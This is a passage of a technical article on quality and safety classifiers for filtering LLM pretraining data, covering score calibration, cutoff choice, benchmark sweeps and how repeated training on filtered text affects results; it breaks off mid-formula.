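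With a corrected probability, a developer can calculate a cutoff from how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose letting through one harmful document is as bad as losing 20 harmless ones. Removing a document is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being harmful. At a base rate of 1%, that probability corresponds to a score of 0.83 on the balanced classifier. A developer who mistook the scores for probabilities would set the cutoff at 0.048 instead and remove far more harmless text than intended. Likewise, the cutoff of 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't necessarily correspond to a 1% chance of harm.

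The correction needs an estimate of the base rate, which usually means labelling a random sample of the pool. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) kept a cutoff of 0.5 for its safety classifier partly because the true mix of safe and unsafe text is often unknown. The correction also assumes that the harmful and harmless documents in the pool each resemble their counterparts in the training set. If the harmful training examples were research papers and the harmful documents in the pool are forum posts, the formula will give a precise but wrong answer.

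### When only the order matters

The corrected probability always rises with the original score. So a developer who keeps the top 10% of documents will keep the same ones after the correction, even though every score changes. The same is true of any other transformation that preserves the order, as long as the developer uses one classifier and one pool.

Turki and colleagues' French results show how little the score values can matter. With a classifier trained on French, a page needed a score of only 0.045 to be in the top 10% of French web text. If that score were a probability, the filter would be keeping pages that were almost certainly bad. With a classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, the cutoff was even lower, at 0.027, but the two classifiers ranked French pages similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A model trained on the Nordic classifier's selection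 averaged 41.5%, against 40.9% for one trained on the French classifier's selection, a difference small enough to be noise.

Developers who filter by rank therefore have good reason to test the ranking and ignore calibration. Ali and colleagues chose their graders by rank correlation with human grades. Gemma ranked documents best of the models they tried, although it did relatively poorly at matching the exact grades. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a classifier that sorts web pages into fine quality tiers, each with its own weight in the training mix, so the order has to be reliable across the whole range of scores. Its developers judged candidate classifiers mainly by training models on the resulting data, and found that three tests that needed less compute ranked the classifiers in the same order.

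GPT-3's random rule is different because it uses the score in a formula that sets each document's chance of being kept. A document that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance. If only 1% of the pool were good and OpenAI had corrected the scores for that, the same document would have scored 0.083 and had a 0.3% chance. OpenAI chose the strictness of the rule to suit its uncorrected scores, so if it had corrected them, it would have had to choose the strictness again.

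### When the values matter

A fixed cutoff causes problems when a developer applies it to several kinds of text. For example, if a safety classifier is calibrated on balanced data, a document right at a cutoff of 0.9 has an 8% chance of being harmful in a source where 1% of documents are harmful, and a 50% chance in a source where 10% are. The same problem arises between crawl dates if the amount of spam or harmful text changes over time, and between languages if the classifier gives one of them lower scores overall. In Turki and colleagues' French data, a cutoff of 0.045 would keep 10% of pages with the French classifier and fewer with the Nordic one.

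One remedy is to set a separate percentile for each source, much as Ali and colleagues did for each grader. But removing the most suspicious 2% of every source discards 2% even of a source that contains nothing harmful.

*UniGuard* (2026) directly tests how well a cutoff transfers to new data. Its safety classifier decides a case alone only when its confidence is above a cutoff, and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. The researchers tuned the cutoff so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of cases in their development data. With the same cutoff, a version trained without their calibration method decided only 34%, 41% and 42% of cases on three unfamiliar benchmarks, because fewer of its scores were high enough. The classifier screens prompts, responses and the actions of AI agents rather than web pages, so a training-data filter might fare better or worse.

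The scores' exact values also matter for estimating how much harmful text is left after filtering. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of harmful documents left is the sum of the scores of the documents that pass. Suppose 900,000 documents pass a filter, and each scores 0.05 on a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents. Summing the scores gives an estimate of 45,000 harmful documents. Correcting the scores for a 1% base rate before summing them gives about 480.

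*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) describes a procedure for this kind of estimate and uses it to track toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. The researchers have people label a sample, learn how the scores relate to the labels, and apply that relationship to the full data. To do this, they must assume either that a comment with a given score always has the same chance of being toxic, or that the spread of scores within each group, toxic and harmless, stays the same. The two assumptions conflict if the share of toxic comments changes, because under the second, the same score then corresponds to a different chance of being toxic.

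The first assumption is safe for a developer who labels a sample of the pool before filtering, because removing everything above a cutoff does not change the chance that a document scored 0.05 is harmful. Finding enough harmful examples is harder. If 480 of the 900,000 remaining documents are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about one.

### Putting several classifiers on one scale

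Combining classifiers raises the same problem. Nvidia used three to build Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained two of them to predict educational grades from 0 to 5, using labels from two different language models. The third is the DCLM classifier, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Taking the highest of the three raw scores would therefore mostly ignore the DCLM classifier.

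Nemotron-CC used ranks instead. Each classifier sorted all the documents into 20 buckets, numbered 0 to 19, with about 5% of documents in each. A document's final score is the highest of its three bucket numbers, so a document that any classifier places in its top 5% gets a 19 even if the other two place it near the bottom. Ali and colleagues did the opposite and kept a page only if all three of their graders approved. Requiring agreement keeps less text than accepting a high score from any one classifier, but gives more certainty about the quality of what is kept.

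Ranks make the classifiers comparable but do not show whether bucket 15 is better for training than bucket 12. To test this, Su and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with 34% of the new text from one bucket and the rest from the usual mix. They repeated this for the different buckets and used the average test scores to guide how they grouped the 20 buckets into five levels.

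| Quality level | Buckets | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 9.2% |

This resembles a reliability diagram, with score bins along one axis, but the other axis shows how well a model does after training on the text in each bin. For a quality filter, that is arguably more useful than a probability. The measurements are coarse, though. Bucket 19 clearly did best, but buckets 12 to 18 differed only marginally, so the results give little reason to put bucket 18 in a level of its own. Su and colleagues say they had the time and resources to try only one way of combining and grouping the scores.

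They also measured how much two popular classifiers overlap. On one Common Crawl snapshot from 2021, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers together marked 11.4 million documents as high quality. Both classifiers marked only 10.1% of these, while FineWeb-Edu alone marked 35.4% and DCLM alone marked 54.4%. The DCLM classifier therefore marked 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu marked. In a related test on 13 snapshots, it marked 11% of all tokens as high quality, so 22% is perhaps twice what chance would produce.

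Nemotron-CC does not use the FineWeb-Edu classifier, for licensing reasons, so the 10.1% does not measure agreement among the three classifiers it does use. Their agreement can only be inferred from how much text they selected. On the 13 snapshots, they marked 9%, 14% and 11% of tokens as high quality, and the combination marked 25%. If the combination keeps whatever any of the three would keep, it would have marked 14% with complete overlap and 34% with no overlap. The 25% is about midway, so these three also disagree about a lot of text.

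Su and colleagues describe the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers as having a recall of around 10%, but that figure is the share of all tokens each one selected. Calculating recall would require knowing which documents are truly good, and the two classifiers apply different standards. Models trained on a trillion tokens, with the web portion chosen by one classifier or the other, averaged 59.0 with FineWeb-Edu and 58.4 with DCLM. Since two such different selections train models about equally well, it seems unlikely that either score is the probability that a document is good.

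### What calibration tests have found

Most of the direct evidence on calibration comes from guard models, which are safety classifiers that check a chatbot's prompts and responses. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 datasets. They took the probabilities each model gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe" and rescaled them to add up to 1. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for responses. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. Several models were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts, far more often than their accuracy justified.

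The error also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard, a model from Meta, had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. Some of this may come from base rates, since a test set with a larger share of harmful prompts would disrupt the calibration even if the prompts were familiar. A model can classify well and still be badly calibrated. On prompts written to trick chatbots into misbehaving, a guard called WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

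Newer guards seem to be better calibrated, though they were tested on partly different datasets. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 8.75% for their model, LLaDA-Guard, and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Their results also show how poor calibration can hurt performance at a fixed cutoff. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, scoring 89.8 against 84.5 on a measure that averages precision over all possible cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0.5, however, its F1 score was only 68.9%, against 77.6% for LLaDA-Guard. A different cutoff would probably have recovered much of that loss, but finding it would have required labelled prompts.

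One fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant chosen using labelled examples, making an overconfident model's scores less extreme. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can help with a fixed cutoff but not with a percentile one. Liu and colleagues found it useful for responses, but another method, which needs no labelled examples, worked better for prompts.

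Guard models classify conversations, so none of these figures applies directly to web-page filters. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". There is much less evidence on filters for training data. A search of preprints on calibration and data filtering returned ten papers, and only *FinerWeb-10BT* described an attempt to calibrate a quality filter. The search found no published ECE for a quality filter or toxicity scorer. Such tests may well be rare, but ten papers are too few to be sure, and developers may run checks that they never publish.

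Henriksson and colleagues calibrated their classifier's scores because 86% of the lines in their labelled sample were clean, and they worried that this would make the classifier too confident that any given line was clean. They used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the raw scores to the labels, and then cut at fixed scores of 0.50 and 0.90. They published no ECE or reliability diagram, but their histogram allows a rough check. About 75% of lines scored above 0.90 and 8% below 0.50, and the highest score they list is 0.967, so the average must lie between about 0.76 and 0.92. Calibrated scores should average close to 0.86, the share of clean lines. This range includes 0.86, but badly calibrated scores could also have an average within it.

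## How much does a quality cutoff change what a model can do?

Within the range developers usually consider, moving a quality cutoff changes a model's average test score by a few points at most. This change is often no larger than the variation between training runs. The examples of good text used to train the classifier can matter more than the cutoff. A very strict cutoff can make a model worse at tasks that depend on the kinds of text it removes.

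### The DCLM sweep

While building the DCLM dataset, Li and colleagues compared three cutoffs for one classifier. They trained each model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 138 billion tokens.

| Documents kept | CORE | MMLU | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

CORE is an average over 22 tasks that give fairly stable results even for small models, and EXTENDED is an average over all 53 tasks in the benchmark. Both use centred accuracy, which puts random guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

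centred accuracy = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a test with four options per question, random guessing gets about 25% of answers right, so a model that answers 55% correctly scores 40. The 2.3 CORE points between the loosest and strictest cutoffs would equal about 17 more correct answers per 1,000 such questions.

MMLU measures accuracy on four-option questions, so guessing scores about 25%. The model trained on the top 20% did no better. With about 14,000 questions, luck in the choice of questions would shift a score by only about 0.4 points, so the model that scored 29.2 has probably learned something the other has not. But both models score close to chance, so the five-point gap is a poor guide to how much a stricter cutoff would help a stronger model.

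The strictest cutoff does not give the best results on EXTENDED. The 53 tasks in EXTENDED include the CORE tasks, so scores on the other 31 can be calculated separately. On those 31, the models averaged about 7.5 with the top 10%, 8.5 with the top 15% and 7.2 with the top 20%. Either the stricter cutoff helps mainly on the CORE tasks, or the remaining tasks are too hard for these models to show a difference.

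The strictest cutoff tested gave the best CORE score, so we can't tell from the sweep whether 5% would have been better. Li and colleagues tightened the cutoff for the last stage of training their largest model, but they also added mathematical text at that stage, so the cutoff's effect can't be isolated. CORE and MMLU scores fell steadily from 10% to 20%, which is decent evidence of a trend. However, run-to-run variation was largely unmeasured, so the gap of about one CORE point between neighbouring cutoffs could be partly noise.

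They got larger differences by keeping the cutoff at 10% and changing the classifier's good examples.

| Good examples | CORE | MMLU | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2, roughly as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2, pages that Reddit users linked to | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

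The explanations in the first row came from popular posts on the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". CORE varies by 6.3 points here, nearly three times as much as in the cutoff sweep. With the best examples, even the loosest cutoff scored 38.7, higher than the strict cutoff did with any other examples.

A strict cutoff may even do harm if the classifier's examples are badly chosen. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, which uses rules and deduplication but no quality classifier of this kind, scored 36.9 on CORE, higher than the models trained on data filtered by the Wikipedia and OpenWebText2 classifiers. The comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues applied their classifiers to their own reproduction of RefinedWeb.

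Other choices also matter more than the cutoff. When Li and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the finished DCLM dataset for about 140 billion tokens, it scored 44.1 on CORE. The finished dataset also keeps the top 10%, so something else in the preparation or training added 3.1 points. Doubling the training text raised CORE to 48.9 and MMLU from 38.3 to 50.8.

### Sweeps in other languages

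In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tried the same three cutoffs on FineWeb2 text in Chinese, German and French. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 70 billion and 119 billion tokens. They tested two kinds of classifier: a small neural network and the fast, word-based fastText type that DCLM uses. They trained each kind on either a smaller set of good examples, mostly exam questions and human-written instructions, or a larger set that added many machine-generated ones.

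Each result is a model's average rank across the tests, so lower is better. The ranks appear to run from 1 to 26, with models from both training lengths ranked together.

| Classifier and examples | Top 10% | Top 15% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, larger set | 8.85 | 9.44 | 11.97 |
| Neural network, smaller set | 11.95 | 11.70 | 11.37 |
| fastText, larger set | 13.92 | 16.27 | 16.51 |
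| fastText, smaller set | 14.74 | 14.62 | 15.62 |

The models trained on unfiltered FineWeb2 had an average rank of 18.55, worse than those trained on data filtered with any of the classifiers at any cutoff. With the larger example set, a 10% cutoff was best. With the smaller set, the neural network did best at 20% and fastText at 15%, though the margins were small enough to ignore. The best cutoff therefore depends on the classifier, and a developer who retrains the classifier should test the cutoff again. The ranks combine three languages, so they do not show which cutoff was best for each language, or how large the differences in accuracy were.

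Messmer and colleagues published accuracies for English, comparing their own top-10% selection from FineWeb with three existing datasets. They trained each model on 119 billion tokens.

| Test | FineWeb | Their top 10% | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 58.8 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 69.7 |
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.0 | 31.6 | 34.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 59.3 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
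| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.2 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 74.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 3.7 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 3.2 |

FineWeb has no quality classifier, so the first column is the baseline. Strict filtering raised science scores by 6 to 11 points and slightly lowered physical common sense. FineWeb-Edu, with its minimum grade of 3, did best on school science and worst on everyday scenes and trivia. An average over these tests would depend heavily on how many covered school subjects. In English, Chinese, German and French, the filtered models needed only about 20 billion tokens, a sixth of the full run, to reach the unfiltered models' final accuracy.

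The classifier's good examples included MMLU itself, so it could have raised test scores by selecting pages that contain the test questions. To check, Messmer and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a test, which was 0.19% of the filtered English documents and 0.16% of the unfiltered ones. They then trained new models on both versions. The filtered data's advantage stayed at about 8 points on ARC-Easy but shrank from 3.7 points to 1.7 on MMLU. Some of that change may be chance, because there was only one run per dataset. When Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions they could find from DCLM, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

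Turki and colleagues looked for the best cutoff for each of four languages. They ranked the pages with one multilingual classifier and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens. The figures are average accuracies.

| Language | Unfiltered | Top 10% | Top 15% | Top 20% | Top 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5 | 40.6 | 42.1 | | |
| Spanish | 36.4 | 38.6 | 39.0 | | |
| Chinese | 40.2 | 42.4 | 42.1 | | |
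| Arabic | 37.1 | 37.0 | | 37.1 | 37.6 |

The best cutoffs were 15% for French and Spanish, 10% for Chinese and 56% for Arabic. The evidence for most of these cutoffs is weak, because each figure comes from one run and changing the random seed shifted scores by 0.8 points in French and Spanish and 0.3 in Arabic. Spanish gained only 0.4 points from the looser cutoff, and Chinese lost 0.3.

The French gain of 1.5 points is larger than the measured noise, but about three quarters of it comes from two of the eight tests. Accuracy rose by 5 points on a set of exam questions with a regional focus and by 3.6 points on a pronoun test. The French scores on the pronoun test are consistent with the test having only 83 questions, in which case the rise would be three more correct answers.

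Arabic differs because it has less text. Messmer and colleagues had earlier kept 56% of Arabic documents and 65% of Danish ones to leave about 70 billion tokens in each language. To try stricter Arabic cutoffs, Turki and colleagues had to repeat the filtered text five times for the top 20% and ten times for the top 10%. The slightly lower scores could be due to the repetition, the cutoff, or neither, since all the Arabic results are within 0.6 points of each other.

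These studies use percentages partly because a fixed minimum grade keeps different shares of the data in different languages. A minimum grade of 3 keeps 8% of the tokens in English FineWeb. *DAiSy* (2026) applied the same minimum to six other languages, using a multilingual version of the classifier, and kept only 1.56% of documents.

### Why the best cutoff may not need to be exact

Neighbouring cutoffs would differ little in their results if the curve of performance against strictness were nearly flat around its best point. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why this could happen in models that learn from images paired with captions, when some captions belong to the wrong image.

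Their filter works in three steps. A first model learns from half of the pairs, mistakes included. It then scores how well each pair in the other half matches, and the filter keeps those above a cutoff. A second model learns from what remains. In simplified form, the error of the second model is proportional to

1 / (*s* × √*m*)

where *m* is the number of pairs kept and *s* is how well they match on average, on a scale where properly matched pairs average 1 and random ones average 0. A stricter cutoff raises *s* and lowers *m*, so each step helps in one way and hurts in the other.

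Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 pairs match. Without a filter, the matching share *s* is 0.3 and the error is proportional to 1/(0.3 × √10,000), or 0.033. A perfect filter would keep only the 3,000 matching pairs, and this figure would fall to 1/√3,000, or 0.018. Too strict a filter raises the error because *s* has little room left to rise while *m*, the number of pairs kept, continues to fall.

The researchers simulated 10,000 pairs, 30% of which matched, and measured how far the model's answer was from the true one.

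| Pairs kept | Error (×10⁻⁴) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.8 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 11.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 16.5 | 2.0 |

Keeping only 1% of the image-caption pairs is worse than keeping all of them, but the error barely changes between keeping 30% and keeping 50%, even though at least two in five of the pairs kept at 50% must be wrong. The wrong pairs that are kept are the ones that scored highest. By luck, their captions come fairly close to describing the image, so the model can still learn from them.

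In a simulation like this, unlike in real training runs, the true answer is known, and each run takes so little computing that the researchers could repeat it and report how much the results varied. The simulation shows that the trade-off between purity and quantity can by itself produce a wide flat region, but not where that region lies for web text. The simulated model is linear, the noise follows a bell curve, and captions go wrong at random, whereas bad web pages are often bad in the same few ways.

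The simulation also differs from the DCLM sweep in how a strict cutoff affects the amount of training data. In the simulation, keeping 1% of pairs leaves the second model with very little data. In the DCLM sweep, Li and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, so any harm from strict filtering must have a cause other than a shortage of data.

### When a stricter filter makes a model worse

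Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI found such harm in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*. Gao applied GPT-3's random rule at six levels of strictness, the strictest of which discarded 93% of documents from Common Crawl. The classifier's good examples came from OpenWebText2. At each level, Gao filtered enough raw text to leave 40 gigabytes, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it and tested the model on 13 tasks.

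Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tasks were too hard or too noisy to show any pattern. Accuracy on most of the others also rose and then fell, though it peaked at different filter levels, and the strictest filter was almost never the best. For comparison, OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its documents for GPT-3, more than Gao did at any level. Gao's error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs.

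Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good guide once people select for it too hard. The classifier's score measures resemblance to OpenWebText2, which is only a proxy for quality. A mild filter removes spam, which is both low in quality and unlike OpenWebText2. As the filter gets stricter, it has to choose among decent pages, and the score rewards superficial resemblance more and more.

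Scoring errors alone don't explain why a stricter cutoff would make a model worse. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow the same bell curve. A page that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average, and a page that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. A stricter cutoff therefore still improves the average page, though only half as much as it raises the average score. If the model gets worse, the filter must also be removing something useful.

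Gao tested whether filtering was removing variety from the text, using a second classifier to measure how much of the filtered text resembled books rather than OpenWebText. Low-quality pages don't resemble books, so a filter that selected for quality should have raised the share of book-like text. Instead, the share stayed roughly level until the filter had discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts followed a similar pattern but began to fall earlier.

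Performance also fell on the tasks closest to these kinds of text, but later. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can finish passages from novels, dropped only after the filter had discarded about another 20% of the pool. Gao suggests that the timing differs because the tasks and the text samples don't match closely enough. The evidence is consistent with the loss of book-like text causing the lower scores, but doesn't prove it. Putting that text back and checking whether the scores recover would be a more direct test.

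The DCLM results support Gao's account. Li and colleagues tried four sets of good examples for the classifier. OpenWebText2 was the worst, and at a cutoff of 10% it scored below RefinedWeb. With the set they chose, tightening the cutoff to 10% still improved CORE. How strict a filter can be before it does harm seems to depend on what the classifier has learned to select.

### Better test scores, worse predictions

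*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, which first appeared in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, examines what a strict filter selects. Researchers from Apple and the University of Oxford trained classifiers on several sets of good examples and used them to rank RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-ranked fraction at each cutoff, which always contained enough text to avoid repetition.

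They measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, the school science test, and loss on the good examples, which is how badly a model predicts that text. If a filter finds text like the good examples, a stricter cutoff should improve both.

Accuracy mostly kept rising as the cutoff became stricter, except with a classifier trained on mathematical web pages, where the strictest cutoffs lowered it, probably because the selected text was too specialised. But loss on the good examples improved only up to a point and then got worse for every set except the ARC-Easy questions. With two of the sets, the strictest cutoffs produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

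The cause is how the classifier ranks text. Like any classifier trained on balanced data, it ideally ranks text by how many times more common such text is among the good examples than on the web. A document can therefore rank highly because it is typical of the good examples or because it is rare on the web.

| Kind of text | Share of good examples | Share of web pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style explanations | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
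| Ordinary articles | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Chat and lists | 30% | 79.9% | 0.4 |

The top 20% of this pool is almost entirely articles, the most common kind of good example. The top 0.1% contains only exam-style explanations. A model trained on those explanations might do very well on exams but get worse at predicting the other 90% of the good examples.

The researchers split one set of good examples into ten groups by score. As the cutoff became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring group was also the most useful for ARC-Easy. Further training on that group alone improved a model's accuracy on the test, but the same amount of training on the whole set did not.

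The gap Gao suspected between score and target exists, but whether it does harm depends on the target. Strict filtering made these models worse at predicting good text in general but better at answering science questions. In one experiment, the researchers treated the top 20% of the web pool as a new set of good examples, trained a second classifier on it, and kept the top 1% of the pool by the new scores. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the top 20%.

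Most of this evidence comes from very small models and a single test, ARC-Easy, chosen because such models can score above chance on it. Strict filtering may also raise scores on ARC-Easy more than on most tests. Messmer and colleagues saw large gains on it too, but little or no gain on HellaSwag and small losses on PIQA.

The classifiers also learned some features unrelated to quality. One set of good examples consisted of short texts, and the classifier trained on it favoured short web pages. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the shorter good examples, and stopped only when they also matched the good examples and ordinary pages in length. This kind of bias matters more at strict cutoffs, where many pages already have enough substance and small differences in score decide which ones stay.

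When the researchers trained models on separate bands of the ranking, those trained on text from the middle predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did, possibly because the middle is more varied. The researchers advise developers to use quality filters to remove bad text in bulk and not to search for a tiny "golden" subset. That advice fits their loss measurements better than their ARC-Easy results, which mostly favoured the smaller subsets.

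## Does the best cutoff depend on computing power and the supply of data?

The best cutoff depends on both, because a strict cutoff leaves less text, and a developer with a lot of computing power then has to train on the same text more than once. The DCLM sweep did not measure the effect of this repetition, because the top 10% of the data contained enough text for its short training runs.

Suppose a developer has a pool of 10 trillion tokens. The number of epochs depends on both the cutoff and the length of training.

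| Share of pool kept | 4-trillion-token run | 40-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (1 trillion tokens) | 4 epochs | 40 epochs |
| 40% (4 trillion tokens) | 1 epoch | 10 epochs |

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and others, who found that a model can go through the same text about four times before the gains fall clearly behind those from new text. Forty epochs on the strictly filtered text would be far beyond that, so the looser cutoff might be better for the longer run, even if the stricter one gave better results in every short test.

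Some developers already face this choice. A common rule for using compute efficiently, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes through the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto add in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) that many developers train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

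### How data loses value with repetition

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, gave the first formal account of this trade-off, using models that learn to match images with captions. They started from an ordinary scaling law, which gives a model's error *y* after it has trained on *n* samples:

y = a × n^b + d

Here *d* is the error that no amount of training removes, *a* is a constant that sets the scale, and *b* is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. The researchers sorted image-caption pairs by quality and fitted a separate *b* to each tenth. The best tenth had a *b* of −0.18, and the fourth-best had a *b* of −0.10. Doubling the number of samples therefore cuts the removable part of the error by 12% for the best tenth and 7% for the fourth-best.

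They then assumed that data becomes less useful each time the model sees it. After *k* earlier passes, the value of *b* is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of repeats that halves the data's usefulness. They also write this as b × δ^k, where δ is the fraction of usefulness that survives each pass. With a half-life of 4, for example, δ is 0.84, and the best tenth falls from −0.18 on the first pass to −0.09 on the fifth. An unseen pair from the fourth-best tenth, at −0.10, is then worth slightly more. This roughly matches the fitted curves, in which the best tenth became less useful than the fourth-best after four epochs.

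To get the error after several passes, the law multiplies the effects of each one:

y = a × n₁^b₁ × (n₂/n₁)^b₂ × … × (n_k/n_(k−1))^b_k + d

where n_j is the number of samples seen by the end of pass *j* and b_j is the usefulness of the data on that pass.

When a developer mixes several tenths of the data, the law averages their usefulness and multiplies each half-life by the number of tenths, so a half-life of 4 becomes 12 in a mix of three. The half-life grows because these models learn by comparing each image with the captions of other pairs, and three times as much data allows nine times as many comparisons. Language models don't learn this way, so the fitted numbers can't be applied to text.

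The law let the researchers predict the best cutoff for a pool of 128 million pairs without training on any of the mixes.

| Samples seen in training | Best cutoff | Epochs of the kept data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Top 10% | Up to 8 |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% | 4 to 14 |
| Above 350 million | Top 30% | More than 9 |

Actual training runs gave matching results at both ends of the range. Keeping the top 10% of the data worked best at 32 million samples, and keeping the top 30% worked best at 640 million.

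Goyal and colleagues also compared training on unfiltered data with training on data selected by the filter used to build LAION, a popular image dataset. That filter keeps pairs whose image and caption have a similarity score above 0.28, about 10% of the pool. At 128 million training samples, counting repeats, it raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times. The researchers did not establish whether their fitted values would hold for a pool 100 times larger.

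### Ten epochs of strict data or one of loose data

For language models, Fang and colleagues found that training repeatedly on strictly filtered text can still work better than training once on more loosely filtered text. They compared RefinedWeb, a rule-filtered dataset, with DCLM, which keeps the 10% of RefinedWeb documents that a classifier ranks highest. Some models made one pass through RefinedWeb, while others made ten passes through a tenth as much DCLM text, so the total number of tokens was the same.

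Repetition did some harm. The table shows CORE scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM text. The columns differ in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text.

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
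| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

At the default weight decay, training for ten epochs lowered the score by 6.1 points. Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of that loss. With doubled weight decay, ten epochs of DCLM beat one epoch of RefinedWeb across the compute budgets tested, and at the largest budget the lead was wider on MMLU than on CORE. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs. That means roughly tripling it for ten epochs, though doubling worked better in their table.

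A strictly filtered dataset can still produce a worse model than a less strictly filtered one if it contains too little distinct text for the model's size. The researchers fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, then reduced the amount of distinct DCLM text. Once the distinct text fell below the Chinchilla amount, training on repeated DCLM text could give worse results than training on RefinedWeb for one epoch. Repetition did less harm when models were trained on more tokens per parameter, and more harm when larger models were trained on the same number of tokens.

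DCLM also contains repeats within a single epoch, because its builders removed duplicates only within separate portions of the crawl. Near-duplicates made up 33% of documents in a version built from a small part of the crawl and 83% in one built from 20 times as many files. A short test on a small sample therefore understates how much repetition a full-scale run would involve.

Fang and colleagues also found that the best cutoff changed with the supply of text when they chose how many copies of each document to include. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. When they could draw on all of DCLM, single copies of the highest-ranked documents gave the best CORE score, 46.1, against 44.4 for a random sample. Allowing up to four copies, with more for better documents, gave 46.0. When they cut the supply to 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates, allowing up to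 five copies, with more for better documents, gave 41.2, and using five copies of only the best documents gave 40.4. A gradual scheme like the Olmo team's curves therefore seems more useful when text is scarce, although the gap is small.

In the main comparison, models trained for only one epoch on RefinedWeb, the more loosely filtered dataset. Fang and colleagues expect that if text were much scarcer than compute, a few epochs of RefinedWeb would beat many epochs of DCLM.

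### Larger models and longer training favour looser data

In *InfoLaw* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance fitted a law for language models that includes quality, repetition and model size. They ranked 3.7 trillion tokens of web text by quality, divided them into six buckets, and trained 27 models, with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on three mixes of the buckets.

The law treats training as gathering information from each bucket:

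information = f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

- *f* is the value of the bucket's text
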